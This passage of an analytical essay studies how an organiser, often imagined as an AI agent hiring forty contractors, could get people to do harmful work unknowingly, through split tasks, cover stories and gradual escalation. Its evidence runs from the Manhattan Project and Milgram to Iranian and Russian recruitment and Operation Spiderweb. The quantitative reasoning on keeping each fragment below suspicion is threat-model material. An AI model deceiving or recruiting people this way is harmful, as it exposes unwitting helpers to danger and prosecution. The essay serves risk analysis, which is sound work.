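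Cutting the work more finely protects the organiser from the helpers, but not from a platform or a bank that can link the fragments. Suppose the organiser cuts the ten pieces into forty and the total evidence stays the same. Each fragment is then only about 1.5 times likelier under a harmful project, because four 1.5s multiplied together make roughly five. A helper's odds that the project is harmful drop from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 6,700, but anyone who collects all forty fragments still arrives at odds of about 977 to 1.

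The factor of five also depends on the helper's expertise. A courier would see only a drum of some chemical, but a chemist might know that the chemical has just two uses. The hardest pieces of a project tend to need specialists, who are the helpers most likely to recognise what they have been given. An organiser can split such a piece further, but once it is no longer a job that a specialist would normally do, its oddness is a clue.

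### Matching faces for a government

Before AI agents could hire anyone, Zittrain (2008), in *Ubiquitous Human Computing*, described the moral problem with dividing work this way on online markets such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do tiny tasks for as little as a cent each. Someone who chooses a career with a tobacco company can weigh what the company does, but a person who labels one picture for an unnamed client loses the chance to judge what Zittrain calls the "moral valence" of the work.

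One of the paper's examples had already happened. Websites often ask visitors to prove they are human by reading distorted letters, a test called a captcha. Spammers wanted their software to post on such sites, so they set up other sites that offered free pornography to anyone who solved a captcha first. The captcha came from the site the spammer was trying to get into, and visitors who solved it let the spammer's software in without even knowing they had done a job.

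The better-known example is hypothetical. In the 2009 article, written after the protests over that year's Iranian election, Zittrain imagined Iran's leaders using Mechanical Turk to identify demonstrators. *The sinister powers of crowdsourcing* (Campbell, 2009) describes how this would work. Each worker would compare a face from a protest photograph with five random photographs from the national identity-card database and say whether any matched. Workers in India or the United States might do this over lunch, for a few cents, without knowing what a match would lead to. Zittrain estimated that checking each protester against 72 million citizens would cost $17,000.

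That figure looks too low for the design as described, since it comes to about a fortieth of a cent per face. At one cent for every five faces, searching the whole database would cost $144,000, or about half that on average if the search stopped when somebody found the match. A government could reduce the cost by first sorting the photographs by sex and age. A state that wants to find the leaders of a protest could afford any of these sums, and software can now compare faces without the workers.

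Zittrain's price also doesn't account for errors. If workers wrongly report a match for one face in 10,000, a search through 72 million faces produces about 7,200 false matches for each protester. The organiser can cheaply remove most of them by sending those 7,200 faces to a second set of workers, who don't need to know any more than the first. The second set would still report genuine lookalikes as matches.

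Iran could get some help without hiding the purpose. Campbell mentions an Iranian website that was already offering rewards for naming people in photographs of the protests. Everyone who answered knew what the names were for, so only people willing to inform on protesters would help. Splitting up the work to hide its purpose would have opened it to people who sympathised with the protesters.

A volunteer project later borrowed the idea to look for people missing after the 2010 Haiti earthquake. Its organisers answered "Yes and no" when asked whether it had succeeded, according to The Future of the Internet, a blog connected with Zittrain's work. The Pentagon's Project Maven and Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb are better evidence that such schemes can work. Both reportedly used helpers who did not know what they were part of.

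### What secrecy cost the Manhattan Project

The largest well-documented case of people working on something they did not understand is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. A state at war ran it and could censor letters and dismiss curious workers, and most of the workers would probably have approved of the purpose. The project is therefore weak evidence on whether people can be led into work they would refuse if they understood it. It is much better evidence on the drawbacks of keeping them ignorant.

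General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, feared that an enemy spy network might collect stray phrases and place names and reconstruct the project from them, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*. The project therefore controlled how everyone talked and wrote, using censors, pledges of silence and a poster campaign against "loose talk". Even so, it had more than 1,500 leak investigations, a figure that the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) takes from the official history. An investigation did not necessarily mean that a secret had been lost, but each one required work.

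Secrecy also nearly caused a disaster at Oak Ridge. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman tells how Emilio Segrè, a colleague from Los Alamos, went to the plant because its staff kept getting their measurements wrong. The Army had not wanted him to go. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They saw no reason not to, because they did not know it could explode.

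The Army had considered the danger and had worked out that the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb. But the Army did not know that water slows neutrons down and makes them far more effective, so that a small fraction of that amount, in solution, could start a reaction and kill the people nearby. When Feynman inspected the plant, he found it was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall.

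The mistake at Oak Ridge lay in how the jobs fitted together, not in how anyone had done their own, and only people in New Mexico could recognise it. An officer wanted Feynman to give the staff a list of rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood the physics, and a colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up groups to make its own safety calculations, and its engineers redesigned the plant.

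People who don't know what their work is for can catch some errors more easily than others. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes how the hand-computing group at Los Alamos ran the more significant calculations twice, with Frankel or another supervisor checking the results at points along the way. Doing the work twice exposes a slip by one person but not a mistake in the instructions, because two people who follow the same wrong instruction will get the same result.

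The agent with forty contractors has the same weakness. If a designer misspells the supplier's name, a second designer's version would reveal it. But if the agent gives the designer one address and the person collecting the post another, both contractors can do exactly what it asked and the invoices will still go out with an address where nobody picks up the replies. In an ordinary firm, somebody would probably notice and mention it. Forty fragments make 780 possible pairs, and although most of the pairs are unrelated, only the agent knows which ones matter to each other. An AI may well keep track of them better than a human planner, but it still has to think of a problem before it can check for it.

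### Feynman's computing staff

The most quoted evidence that secrecy slows people down is Feynman's story about the young soldiers who ran the IBM punched-card machines at Los Alamos. The Army had picked them for their technical ability but didn't tell them what their work was for. They punched in numbers they didn't understand, and the work went slowly. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose of the calculations, the soldiers began inventing better methods and working at night without supervision. According to Feynman, they had done three problems in nine months before the explanation and did nine in three months after it.

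That is nine times the rate, and the historians' figures broadly support it. Archer says the group completed less than one problem a month before the talk, which was probably in March 1945, and 12 from April to July. That is three a month, as Feynman remembered. Lewis says the time per problem fell from three months to about three weeks.

It is harder to tell how much of this gain came from the soldiers being told. According to Archer, a major part came from running up to three problems through the machines at once, each on cards of a different colour, so that fewer machines stood idle. That could account for at most a factor of three. The soldiers thought of it after Feynman's talk, and perhaps because of it, but somebody could have simply ordered them to do it.

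The laboratory had also begun using faster multiplying machines in November 1944, and Feynman had replaced Stanley Frankel in January 1945. By Feynman's account, Frankel had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that nobody was supervising the work. Faster machines and closer supervision would have helped even a group that knew nothing about the project's purpose.

One of the soldiers' inventions does seem to have needed understanding. When they found a mistake in a pack of cards, they used to go back and repeat the work. Then they noticed that in each cycle an error affected only the cards near it, so they recalculated a small deck around the mistake and caught up with the main pack before the error had spread far. Someone who treated the job as punching holes would probably not have thought of this.

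The women who ran the uranium machines at Oak Ridge are a counterexample. In Rockwell's account, they did extraordinarily well, and when scientists with doctorates came by to improve the settings, output tended to fall until the operator took over again. Lantero (2018) adds in *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* that they beat a group of scientists in a contest. When something went wrong, the scientists wanted to work out why, while the operators just told a supervisor.

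The difference probably comes from the kind of work. An operator turned knobs and watched a dial, which showed her at once whether she was doing well, so she didn't need to understand uranium. The soldiers had no such dial, and to improve their procedure they had to know what the calculation was for. Dividing the work didn't slow them down. Before the machines arrived, Feynman had tested the method on a roomful of women with desk calculators. Each did a single operation and passed the result on, and they were much faster than when each person did all the steps. Lewis notes that nobody ever told the hand-computing group what the work was for, and that the group kept working through the whole war.

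A helper's ignorance therefore hinders a project little when each fragment has its own test of success, as a translation or a delivery does, but a good deal when the helper has to improvise. The leaders of Los Alamos accepted that their senior scientists needed to know more than their own fragments, and Robert Oppenheimer, the director, insisted on weekly meetings where they could discuss the whole problem. That openness also meant that one person could give away a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, who lived in Feynman's dormitory and lent him a car, was using the same car to carry secrets to the Soviet Union's agents.

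### Doing only a part

Some of the forty contractors will notice something odd in their part of the work. The organiser then has to rely on how people behave when they know or suspect that they are doing a small part of something harmful. Psychologists have tested this mostly with participants who knew everything, so it is a separate effect from ignorance.

In one of Milgram's variations, mentioned earlier, the participant read out the word pairs while a supposed fellow participant gave the shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collected the results of the whole series. In this version 37 of 40 participants continued to the end, compared with 25 of 40 in the standard one. Participants in both versions heard the same cries from the next room and could have stopped at any moment.

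In a 1974 Australian version of Milgram's obedience experiment, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann had some participants pass on the experimenter's orders and others carry them out. Of those who carried out the orders, 28% gave every shock (40% of the men and 16% of the women). Blass (1999) identifies this as the lowest rate in the literature for a standard version of the experiment. Roughly half of those who only passed on the orders continued to the end.

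Blass also describes an unpublished 1982 study by Shelton, in which participants read a detailed summary of Milgram's experiment and answered questions about it. Shelton then asked them to play the experimenter and tell another person to give the shocks. They knew the learner was acting, but not that the person giving the shocks was acting too. This person cursed, came close to tears and begged to stop, yet 22 of the 24 participants kept giving the order up to 450 volts. They had just read about people who obeyed too readily, but apparently didn't see that they were doing the same.

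The participants in these experiments had an authority in the room with them, and the forty contractors do not. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and could be reached only by telephone, only 9 of 40 participants continued to the highest shock. A client who only sends messages on a freelance site probably has less influence over people than a scientist in the room, although a contractor also has much less reluctance to overcome, because they don't hear anyone in pain.

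Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested a different way of sharing responsibility. Participants in Bonn watched a video of mice being gassed, then chose either to take €10 and have a healthy mouse killed or to take nothing and save it. They learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died. Of the participants who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, where eight mice died if even one person took the money, and 58.6% of them took it.

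The explanation is easiest to see as a sum. Let c be how bad a participant would feel about the deaths, measured in units of what €10 is worth to her, and let b be the chance that her own choice decides the matter. Refusing helps only if everyone else refuses too, so someone who cares about consequences takes the money when

c × b ≤ 1

When she decides alone, b is 1, and she takes the €10 only if the deaths bother her less than the money would please her. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other seven will all refuse, she takes it even when the deaths bother her up to four times as much as the money would please her. Participants who thought their choice was less likely to matter were much more likely to take the money. From these answers, Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9% would have had eight mice killed for €10 if deciding alone.

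Every mouse in the group condition died, but the rule would have produced nearly the same outcome without any change in behaviour. If each person had taken the money at the solitary rate of 46%, a group would have had about a 0.7% chance of eight refusals, and there were only 16 groups.

A contractor who turns down one errand in a forty-fragment project can assume that someone else will take it within the hour, so her b is close to zero even though the project needs every piece. She can fairly say "if I don't, somebody will." Reporting the job would have more effect than refusing it, but people who are looking for an excuse may not think of that.

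### Not asking

A contractor who suspects something can also decide not to find out. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, reports the standard experiment on this. A participant chose between $6 for herself with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, she knew her own payoffs but not the stranger's. The stranger's payoffs might be the same as before, or they might be reversed, in which case taking $6 would not hurt the stranger. She could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44% did not click, and generous choices became much less common.

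Linh Vu and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind in *Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and people made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them. Vu and colleagues found signs that people avoid knowing partly because it lets them be selfish and still think well of themselves, though some of those who didn't look may just have been in a hurry.

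In these experiments, participants could learn the truth for free with one click. A contractor who asks gets only a cover story, and may lose the job to someone who doesn't ask. Lantero reports that some operators at Oak Ridge noticed that colleagues who asked too many questions were soon out of work. If two in five people avoid a free click, probably few will risk their pay to ask an awkward question.

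Some people will help with harmful work even if they know its purpose. In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (2015), Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar used one task to hire online workers to attack another by handing over potentially sensitive information from it. About a third of the workers did it, and a higher payment doubled that number. Some may not have seen copying information from one screen to another as an attack, so a third is not the share who would knowingly do serious harm. Still, the result fits the law professor Eric Goldman's reply to Zittrain, in *Zittrain on the Dark Sides of Crowdsourcing*, that telling workers the purpose would not stop those who badly need the money.

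An organiser that dropped the cover stories and offered higher pay instead could be reported by anyone who refused. If a third of the people it asked agreed, it would have to ask about 120 people to fill forty jobs, and 80 of them would refuse knowing what it wanted. Even if higher pay persuaded two in three, about 20 people would refuse.

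## Cases from espionage, war and gig work

Intelligence services have cultivated helpers for months or years, whereas a psychology experiment may last an hour, and some of those helpers are now in prison. Indictments, leaked emails and interviews give fairly good evidence of what the helpers did, but much weaker evidence of what they understood. The organisers in these cases are people, but many of them recruited and paid helpers without meeting them, as an AI agent would have to.

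### Iran's recruits in Israel

Iranian handlers find Israelis mainly through Telegram and other messaging services and offer them money for small jobs, some of which look pointless. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, mentions a young man whose task was to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it. The picture was probably worthless, but the handler learned that the young man would follow an instruction, and he learned that he would be paid for it.

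The jobs then get bigger. The Week's *Iran's covert war* (2025) describes a couple who began with graffiti for $600 and went on to arson, sabotage with acid, an attempt to make a bomb and finally a conspiracy to murder a professor. Police arrested them in October 2024. The murder conspiracy may be overstated, because Crissy (2026) writes in *Iran's Israeli spy network* that the man had agreed only to consider carrying out an assassination. The Week also describes two men from Haifa with gambling debts who took simple photographs, then moved packages they thought held explosives, and then installed a camera facing the road to the defence minister's home.

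These steps are much larger than the bookkeeper's. The handlers relied on money. They can't have relied on recruits failing to notice the change, because nobody could mistake arson for a slight extension of graffiti. The foot-in-the-door effect is also a poor explanation for why the recruits went along, since they were paid from the start. The early jobs may have helped in another way, because a recruit who has already broken the law for an enemy state has a reason to avoid the police.

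*Spy Versus Spy*, an analysis by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, counts 31 plots that more than 45 Israelis carried out for Iran between 2013 and 2025. None led to a successful assassination or other targeted attack, but the Israeli authorities say they stopped several killings at the last minute. In some cases, planning for a murder began as little as nine days after the handler recruited the helper.

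Israeli officials think this haste was a mistake and contrast it with Israel's own practice of preparing agents in Iran for years, according to All Israel News' *Over the past two years, Tehran tried to build a spy ring*. The officials are not neutral, but their criticism is plausible. Recruits asked to commit murder after nine days are probably not much more likely to agree than recruits asked at the start, because the earlier favours have had little time to influence them. The handlers may not have minded losing nearly all their recruits, since most cost them a few hundred dollars and recruiting online put none of their own officers at risk. The Israeli cases are therefore decent evidence that rushed escalation to murder fails, but only weakly indicate how a patient organiser would fare.

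One group did escalate slowly. Its members, of Azeri descent, spied on Israel for about two years, watching military sites. The authorities discovered them when they began to follow a senior military figure whom their handlers wanted them to kill, a task they had not refused. An organiser who escalates therefore has to keep the helper willing and avoid detection by the police at each step, and the worst tasks are usually the easiest to detect.

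### What the Israeli recruits knew

According to the Washington Institute, the Israelis in 25 of the 31 plots knew or at least suspected that they were working for Iran, and many told themselves it wasn't real espionage. But New Lines Magazine reports that most of the at least 70 people arrested more recently were "clueless", in Haaretz's word. They believed they had answered genuine job offers and still didn't realize otherwise after several missions.

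The two groups of recruits may really differ. But a detainee has an obvious reason to deny that he knew, and investigators have a reason to claim he did. The Washington Institute also counts plots, not people, so a plot with one member who was suspicious and three who were not could appear among the 25. And a recruit can accept a job in good faith and become suspicious by the fifth task, so both descriptions can be true of him at different times.

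An indictment of five Israelis, filed on 6 December 2026, describes a change of this kind. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran*, an acquaintance in Ukraine offered a student work watching people suspected of theft or infidelity. The student recruited a soldier, who recruited two more men, and the student's girlfriend also took part. One job was to film a block of flats for hours and try to photograph a resident. The student received $400, and the operative promised the couple another $3,000 if they found the man, a security researcher specialising in Iran.

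A jealous spouse might well pay for that sort of surveillance, so the cover story was plausible at first, but it did not explain why one of the men was later sent to film the Eilat naval base. The operative disliked the footage, and the soldier asked a woman he knew in Eilat to film the base again. She recognised it as a military site and refused. The couple refused to photograph a large balloon after learning that it was at a base. Another member at first refused to film an airport and told two of the others that this was clearly Iranian espionage, and one of them allegedly answered that they should demand more money.

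No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are accurate, the recruits refused at the kind of point Packer's reanalysis of Milgram would lead us to expect, when they learned a new kind of fact. They had filmed buildings before without objecting, but this time they knew the building belonged to the army. Refusing a task did not end the relationship, which prosecutors say the defendants kept up after recognising that it was hostile. If a recruit refuses, an operative can also offer an easier task or find somebody else for the original one. Anyone in that conversation who carried on after the exchange about the airport was no longer unwitting.

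Some recruits may also stop because they aren't paid enough. Prosecutors accused a 72-year-old businessman, who had travelled to Iran twice, of discussing the assassination of Israel's prime minister. Iranian agents gave him €5,000 for attending the meetings, according to the Washington Institute. In Crissy's account, he told his interrogators, "I don't know what would have happened if they had brought me money," meaning a million dollars.

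The courts have been slow. Lior Shalev (2026), in *שמעתם עליהם כשנעצרו בחשד לריגול בשירות איראן. מה קרה להם מאז*, an article for the Israeli site Mako on what became of the suspects, reports that nearly 100 Israelis have been arrested in the past two years on suspicion of spying for Iran. Prosecutors have filed 197 indictments since October 2023 for espionage and serving the enemy. Those charges also cover people Iran didn't recruit, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the Washington Institute's earlier count of 35 indicted Israelis.

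Courts have sentenced only eight of the suspects in the Iranian cases, most of them charged with contact with a foreign agent, a lesser offence than espionage. The heaviest sentence, in a plea bargain, was thirteen and a half years. A student got eleven years for passing on information about tank movements and missile strikes at his father's request. Dozens of others are in custody awaiting a verdict, and the government has run a public campaign warning people against such offers. Eight sentences are too few to show how much having known little helps an Israeli defendant.

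### Russia's paid recruits in Europe

Russian intelligence services in Europe also give people gradually more serious tasks, but they more often split the work among several people. *More of the Same* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a foundation in The Hague, lists 151 incidents of sabotage and similar acts that it attributes to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people who took part in them. About 95% had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Nearly all of them wanted the money, including most of the 26 who clearly supported the Kremlin.

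ICCT describes a "dual-escalation principle" in which handlers often start someone on a simple task for a very small sum, then raise both the seriousness of the tasks and the pay, sometimes ending in major arson or a bombing. The bookkeeper's pay doesn't rise, which is part of why she can keep thinking of the requests as ordinary. Raising the pay probably makes a recruit more likely to agree but also better informed, since a sudden tenfold increase suggests that the next job is more serious.

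About 90% of the 172 people acted with at least one other person, often in larger groups. In Lithuania in September 2024, two men tried to burn equipment at a factory that supplied Ukraine's army. They failed, and so did two others who then travelled from Spain. A Cuban citizen was assigned to assess the damage, and a Colombian based in Spain acted as intermediary. None of these jobs required knowledge of the whole network.

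This division of labour may hide the client from the worker, but it does not hide the harm, as it did at Los Alamos. A person who pours petrol on a truck knows that the job is harmful, whoever ordered it, so he is not unwitting by the definition used here. ICCT found that recruiters lured young people under false pretences, and that these recruits often did not know who the client was. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) cites a source in a German security agency who said that low-level agents often can't tell whether they are working for organised crime or a secret service, because there are so many middlemen.

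A cover story can also admit that the task is harmful. After an arson attack on a house failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty for attacking it in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there. Anyone who accepted would have known he was attacking a home but been deceived about why.

Some recruiters ask for serious crimes from the start. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, and its partners used a fictional Estonian who needed money to contact a Telegram account that advertised for saboteurs. In the first conversation, the recruiter told him to practise with a petrol bomb in a forest. The recruiter also offered $10,000 each for burning an armoured vehicle and for a killing. When he said he was alone, the recruiter replied that this was a pity because a group could do more. Officials from four security agencies said the exchange closely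 resembled real cases, although nobody has linked this account to a particular attack.

Officials and journalists often call such recruits "disposable agents". Riehle (2026) disputes the term in *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works*, arguing that Soviet services gave simple tasks to many people, trained the ones who did well and accepted that others would fail, but never recruited people in order to throw them away. Riehle's examples include two Japanese prisoners of war whom the Soviets recruited and sent home. One became a linguist with US Army counterintelligence and did serious damage, while the other became a double agent for the Americans. Riehle thinks the word "disposable" draws attention to recruits who get caught and away from those who are quietly moving on to harder work.

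Riehle's argument rests mostly on the Cold War, when losing an agent meant losing months of training. A handler who hires strangers by text message loses much less. About half of the people in ICCT's dataset travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards, most of them for a few hundred euros. That looks like treating people as expendable, though an organiser can expect to lose most recruits and still promote the few who turn out well.

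Riehle's account also suggests that tasks and pay may rise together for a different reason, because escalation tests who is already willing. Suppose five recruits in a hundred would have set fire to a warehouse on the first day for enough money. The handler gives all hundred small jobs, and the other ninety-five drop out or get caught before the jobs become serious. Everyone who reaches the warehouse will have done smaller jobs first, although those jobs changed nobody's mind. Researchers can't tell from arrest records whether escalation worked this way or by persuasion. The difference matters for an AI that has to win over one particular bookkeeper, because a test only helps an organiser who has many people to try.

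The recruits' fates varied by country. Estonia had convicted nine people in one case by September 2024, with eight more on trial, according to OCCRP. In September 2025, Serbia arrested eleven people whom investigators linked to acts such as leaving pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris. Three men who blew up a railway line in Poland that November went straight back to Belarus. ICCT's dataset has only 1.14 people per incident, although nine in ten acted with somebody else, so either the same groups carried out many of the attacks or investigators have not identified many of the people involved.

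### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, drones flew out from under the roofs of small wooden houses on parked trucks and attacked four Russian military airfields. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it hit 41 aircraft, while NATO estimated that 10 to 13 were completely destroyed. Five Russian truck drivers had set out with the houses, and Ukraine says none of them knew about the attack.

*‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, by the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), describes how the agency set up a haulage company in Chelyabinsk, a city near the Urals. SBU agents rented offices and warehouses, bought five trucks and hired drivers, who carried other cargoes so that the company would look genuine. The SBU also secretly checked that none of the drivers had connections with Russian security services, according to Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which summarises a Wall Street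 Journal investigation.

*Caught in the web* (2025), by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona, describes the job from the drivers' side. Mikhail Ryumin and Vasily Pytikov heard about the work from someone at a truck stop. They repaired used trucks for two months, for about $600 a month, and then set out on what a former colleague says was their first run. The colleague had carried prefabricated houses for almost eight years and said he would have taken this load too. The houses are sealed, and no driver takes the walls apart to look inside. Honest clients send them by road all the time, so a driver can learn almost nothing from the load about whether it is one part of a larger task.

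One driver saw the drones. Litnarovych's *Drunk Drivers, Near Exposure, and a Massive Strike* reports the SBU's first public version, in which an undercover associate accidentally opened a roof in front of him. In the Wall Street Journal's version, the driver noticed that a roof had moved, found the drones and phoned his employer in shock. In both accounts, the organisers told him that the drones monitored wildlife, and he accepted this explanation. The explosives were not visible. The Journal reports that he repaired the roof with the help of a local tractor driver, and RBC-Ukraine's *WSJ uncovers new details of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb* (2025) adds that he sent back a photograph of the roof in place. Vasyl Malyuk, then head of the SBU, said the service reinforced the story with "a suitable bonus payment".

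When the driver found something strange, he asked his boss about it, as a conscientious employee would. Under compartmentalization, the boss has the best reason to lie. It is harder to know whether the driver believed the answer. Malyuk said he did, but a man who had doubts and took the bonus would have behaved the same way, and no driver could now admit to doubts without giving Russian investigators evidence against him. Malyuk also gave the driver's age as 63, which matches none of the ages that Mediazona gives for the five.

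Hiding the purpose made the drivers less dependable. The SBU had planned to strike before 9 May, but drivers disappeared to drink over Easter and the May holidays, and Malyuk said the operation lost about a month. The drivers thought they were delivering cabins, so they had no reason to think the date mattered. When Ryumin's truck broke down on the way and he asked his employer for repair money, the employer said he was in China. Ryumin told his wife he was ready to quit.

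Pytikov may also have died because he did not know what he was carrying. Forces News reports that a driver complained of electrical problems in one of the cabins and then stopped answering calls. Mediazona identifies the dead man as Pytikov, whose truck caught fire on a highway in Russia's far east. A video shows a man entering the smoking trailer with something red in his hand just before an explosion, and Pytikov's former colleague wonders whether it was a fire extinguisher. Somebody who knew what was in the trailer would surely have run away from it. The fire might have destroyed the load whatever the driver knew, and the strike on the fifth airfield never took place. The workers at Oak Ridge were in similar danger from their uranium solution.

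Ryumin was dozing in his cab when a bang woke him and he saw drones leaving his truck. He phoned his wife, who told him to call the police. All four surviving drivers say they called law enforcement and tried to bring the drones down. So the helpers turned against the organisers as soon as they understood what was happening, but by then it made no difference. The couple who ran the haulage company had crossed into Kazakhstan four days earlier.

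Russia charged the four with carrying out a terrorist attack and transporting explosives as part of an organised group. They spent a year and four months in detention. Meduza's *Moscow court frees four truck drivers unwittingly used by Ukraine* (2026) reports that a senior prosecutor refused to approve the indictment because investigators had no direct evidence of guilt and too little circumstantial evidence. The investigators appealed, but a Moscow court released the men on 16 September 2026. The case is still open. According to Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026), they must stay in Moscow, far from their families, and may not use the internet or speak to one another. Investigators had closed the case against Pytikov in February.

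Others who gave the same defence have fared worse. In 2022, a truck bomb damaged the bridge between Russia and Crimea and killed the driver, who also appears not to have known what he was carrying. Eight people who had helped to arrange the shipment are serving life sentences. According to The Insider's *Russian truck drivers who unknowingly transported Ukrainian drones during Operation Spiderweb*, they say they thought the cargo was plastic film for construction, and Malyuk has confirmed that the SBU used them without their knowledge. A Russian court would probably give his statement little weight, since an organiser might also say this to protect a willing accomplice.

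### Labelling pictures for the Pentagon

In 2017, Google was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in thousands of hours of military drone video. The software first needed examples that people had labelled. The Intercept obtained emails showing that Google sent satellite images to a company called CrowdFlower, later Figure Eight, which passed them to online workers. The workers marked what the images showed so that the software could learn to tell trees from buildings. Some sites like this pay as little as a dollar an hour.

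An account executive at Figure Eight confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or that the images were for the military. This was usual, because most of the company's clients stayed anonymous. The company also offered similar image labelling for driverless cars, so a worker who wondered about the purpose could easily think of a harmless explanation. A former worker said clients usually gave some reason, such as helping machines to recognise a product, but did not say which company would receive the data.

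After the project became public, Google employees, who knew more about it than the people who had labelled the images, protested, and several resigned. Executives told them that the contract was worth only $9 million, but internal documents showed that Google expected it to grow to $250 million. Google then decided not to renew the contract. Figure Eight's executive had heard of no complaints from the labellers. They may not have minded, or they may never have found out that they had worked on the project.

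Project Maven was lawful work for an elected government, so it is weak evidence about what the workers would have refused. But it shows that Zittrain's worry about crowd work was realistic. A military project could buy labour from strangers without an elaborate cover story because the market was already anonymous.

### Premise's paid photographers

The app Premise pays people, many of them in developing countries, to photograph places, answer surveys or record the prices of goods. It began by gathering data on international development, according to PetaPixel's *Photo App Turns Users Into Unwitting Spies for US Military* (2021). In June 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company also worked for the US military, and Law in Action's *How to Spy on Your Own Country for $1.25 per day* reproduces much of that report. By 2019, Premise said it had 600,000 contributors in 43 countries.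 The company had received at least $5 million from military projects since 2017.

In a proposal for American special forces in Afghanistan, Premise wrote that tasks should be designed to "safeguard true intent", so contributors would not necessarily know they were taking part in a government operation. Another document described "proxy activities", such as counting bus stops or cash machines, which would get people to walk around while their phones collected data in the background. Details of nearby wireless networks and phone masts can help a military track a target or jam communications.

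This can hide what a worker is producing as well as what it is for. The translator in version B knows what she has produced, even if she doesn't know its purpose. A contributor counting bus stops might not know that the client wants the signals her phone picked up on the way, not the count. The company's privacy policy did disclose that some clients might be governments and that the app could collect data from the phone. Its chief executive said that gathering such openly available data was not intelligence work.

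About half of Premise's clients were private businesses, which made military tasks hard to pick out. Users in Afghanistan got about five tasks a day at roughly 25 cents each, such as photographing supermarkets or money changers. One user in Kabul became suspicious when the app asked for photographs of Shiite mosques, because he knew that Islamic State had attacked the area several times. He thought the tasks might involve spying and did not take them. He never learned who the client was, and his suspicion may have been mistaken.

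Outsiders can also mistake an unwitting helper for a guilty one. IAPP's *Data collection through mobile phone app raising safety concerns* relays a later report from Ukraine, where people accused Premise workers of being Russian agents choosing targets for attacks. The workers had been photographing places for a research project funded by the US Defense Department. Workers who don't know who the client is can say little to defend themselves against such an accusation.

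### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur airport put a liquid containing a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. He died about twenty minutes later. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Đoàn Thị Hương from Vietnam, said they thought they were playing a prank for a video show. Men posing as the show's producers had paid them to rehearse similar pranks on strangers in the weeks before.

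Each woman did one part of the attack. Hương told police that her job was to spray the liquid while Aisyah covered the man's face with a cloth. Some weapons experts suspect that each of them carried only one of two ingredients, which would have protected them from the finished poison, but nobody has proved this.

The rehearsals make the killing a case of both strategies, although it differs from the bookkeeper's case, in which the requests get visibly worse. Aisyah and Hương, if they were telling the truth, did more or less the same thing each time, and the only important change was in the liquid, which they had no way of testing. The rehearsals made the act feel routine, as a series of small favours does, without giving the women any new facts to piece together. This gives an organiser the main benefit of escalation without its main weakness, but it works only when the harmful act looks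 just like a harmless one.

The deception lasted until Kim was dead. Police used airport camera footage to find both women within three days. The footage showed them hurrying to separate washrooms after the attack, which could mean that they knew about the poison or just that they had something unpleasant on their hands. They spent about two years in custody on murder charges. Prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah in March 2019, and she was released. Hương pleaded guilty to causing hurt by dangerous means, was sentenced to three years and four months, and left prison that May. Four North Korean suspects had left the airport soon after the attack and reached Pyongyang.

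### Which cases become public

Publicly known cases are a biased sample, and the bias differs between the two strategies. Escalation mostly comes to light when the police arrest somebody. Suppose, for illustration, that handlers ask 100 recruits to photograph buildings and another 100 to kill, and that the police catch 10 of the first group and 80 of the second. Nearly nine in ten known recruits would then have been asked to kill, compared with half of all recruits. The handlers would look more reckless than they are, and the patient ones would hardly appear. Even a highly visible attack may take years to attribute. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its 2026 update, 29 took place before the second half of 2025, including one in 2023.

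Compartmentalized projects tend to become public when the organiser announces a success, as Ukraine did, or when documents leak. The helpers seldom reveal them, since someone who has translated one price list for a fraud has nothing to report. The number of known projects therefore doesn't show how many stayed hidden. States also ran or paid for all the cases here, and some of those states had years of practice. So the table shows where each strategy worked or failed in the known cases, but it can't give a success rate for either.

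| Case | Strategy | What the helpers knew | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's recruits in Israel | Escalation, often very fast | Disputed; they knew or suspected in 25 of 31 plots, but most of a later group were reportedly "clueless" | Refusals at military sites, and arrests before any killing |
| Russia's recruits in Europe | Escalation of tasks and pay, with some division of labour | Usually that the task was criminal, often not who the client was | Some attacks failed; after others, police caught some of the people who carried them out |
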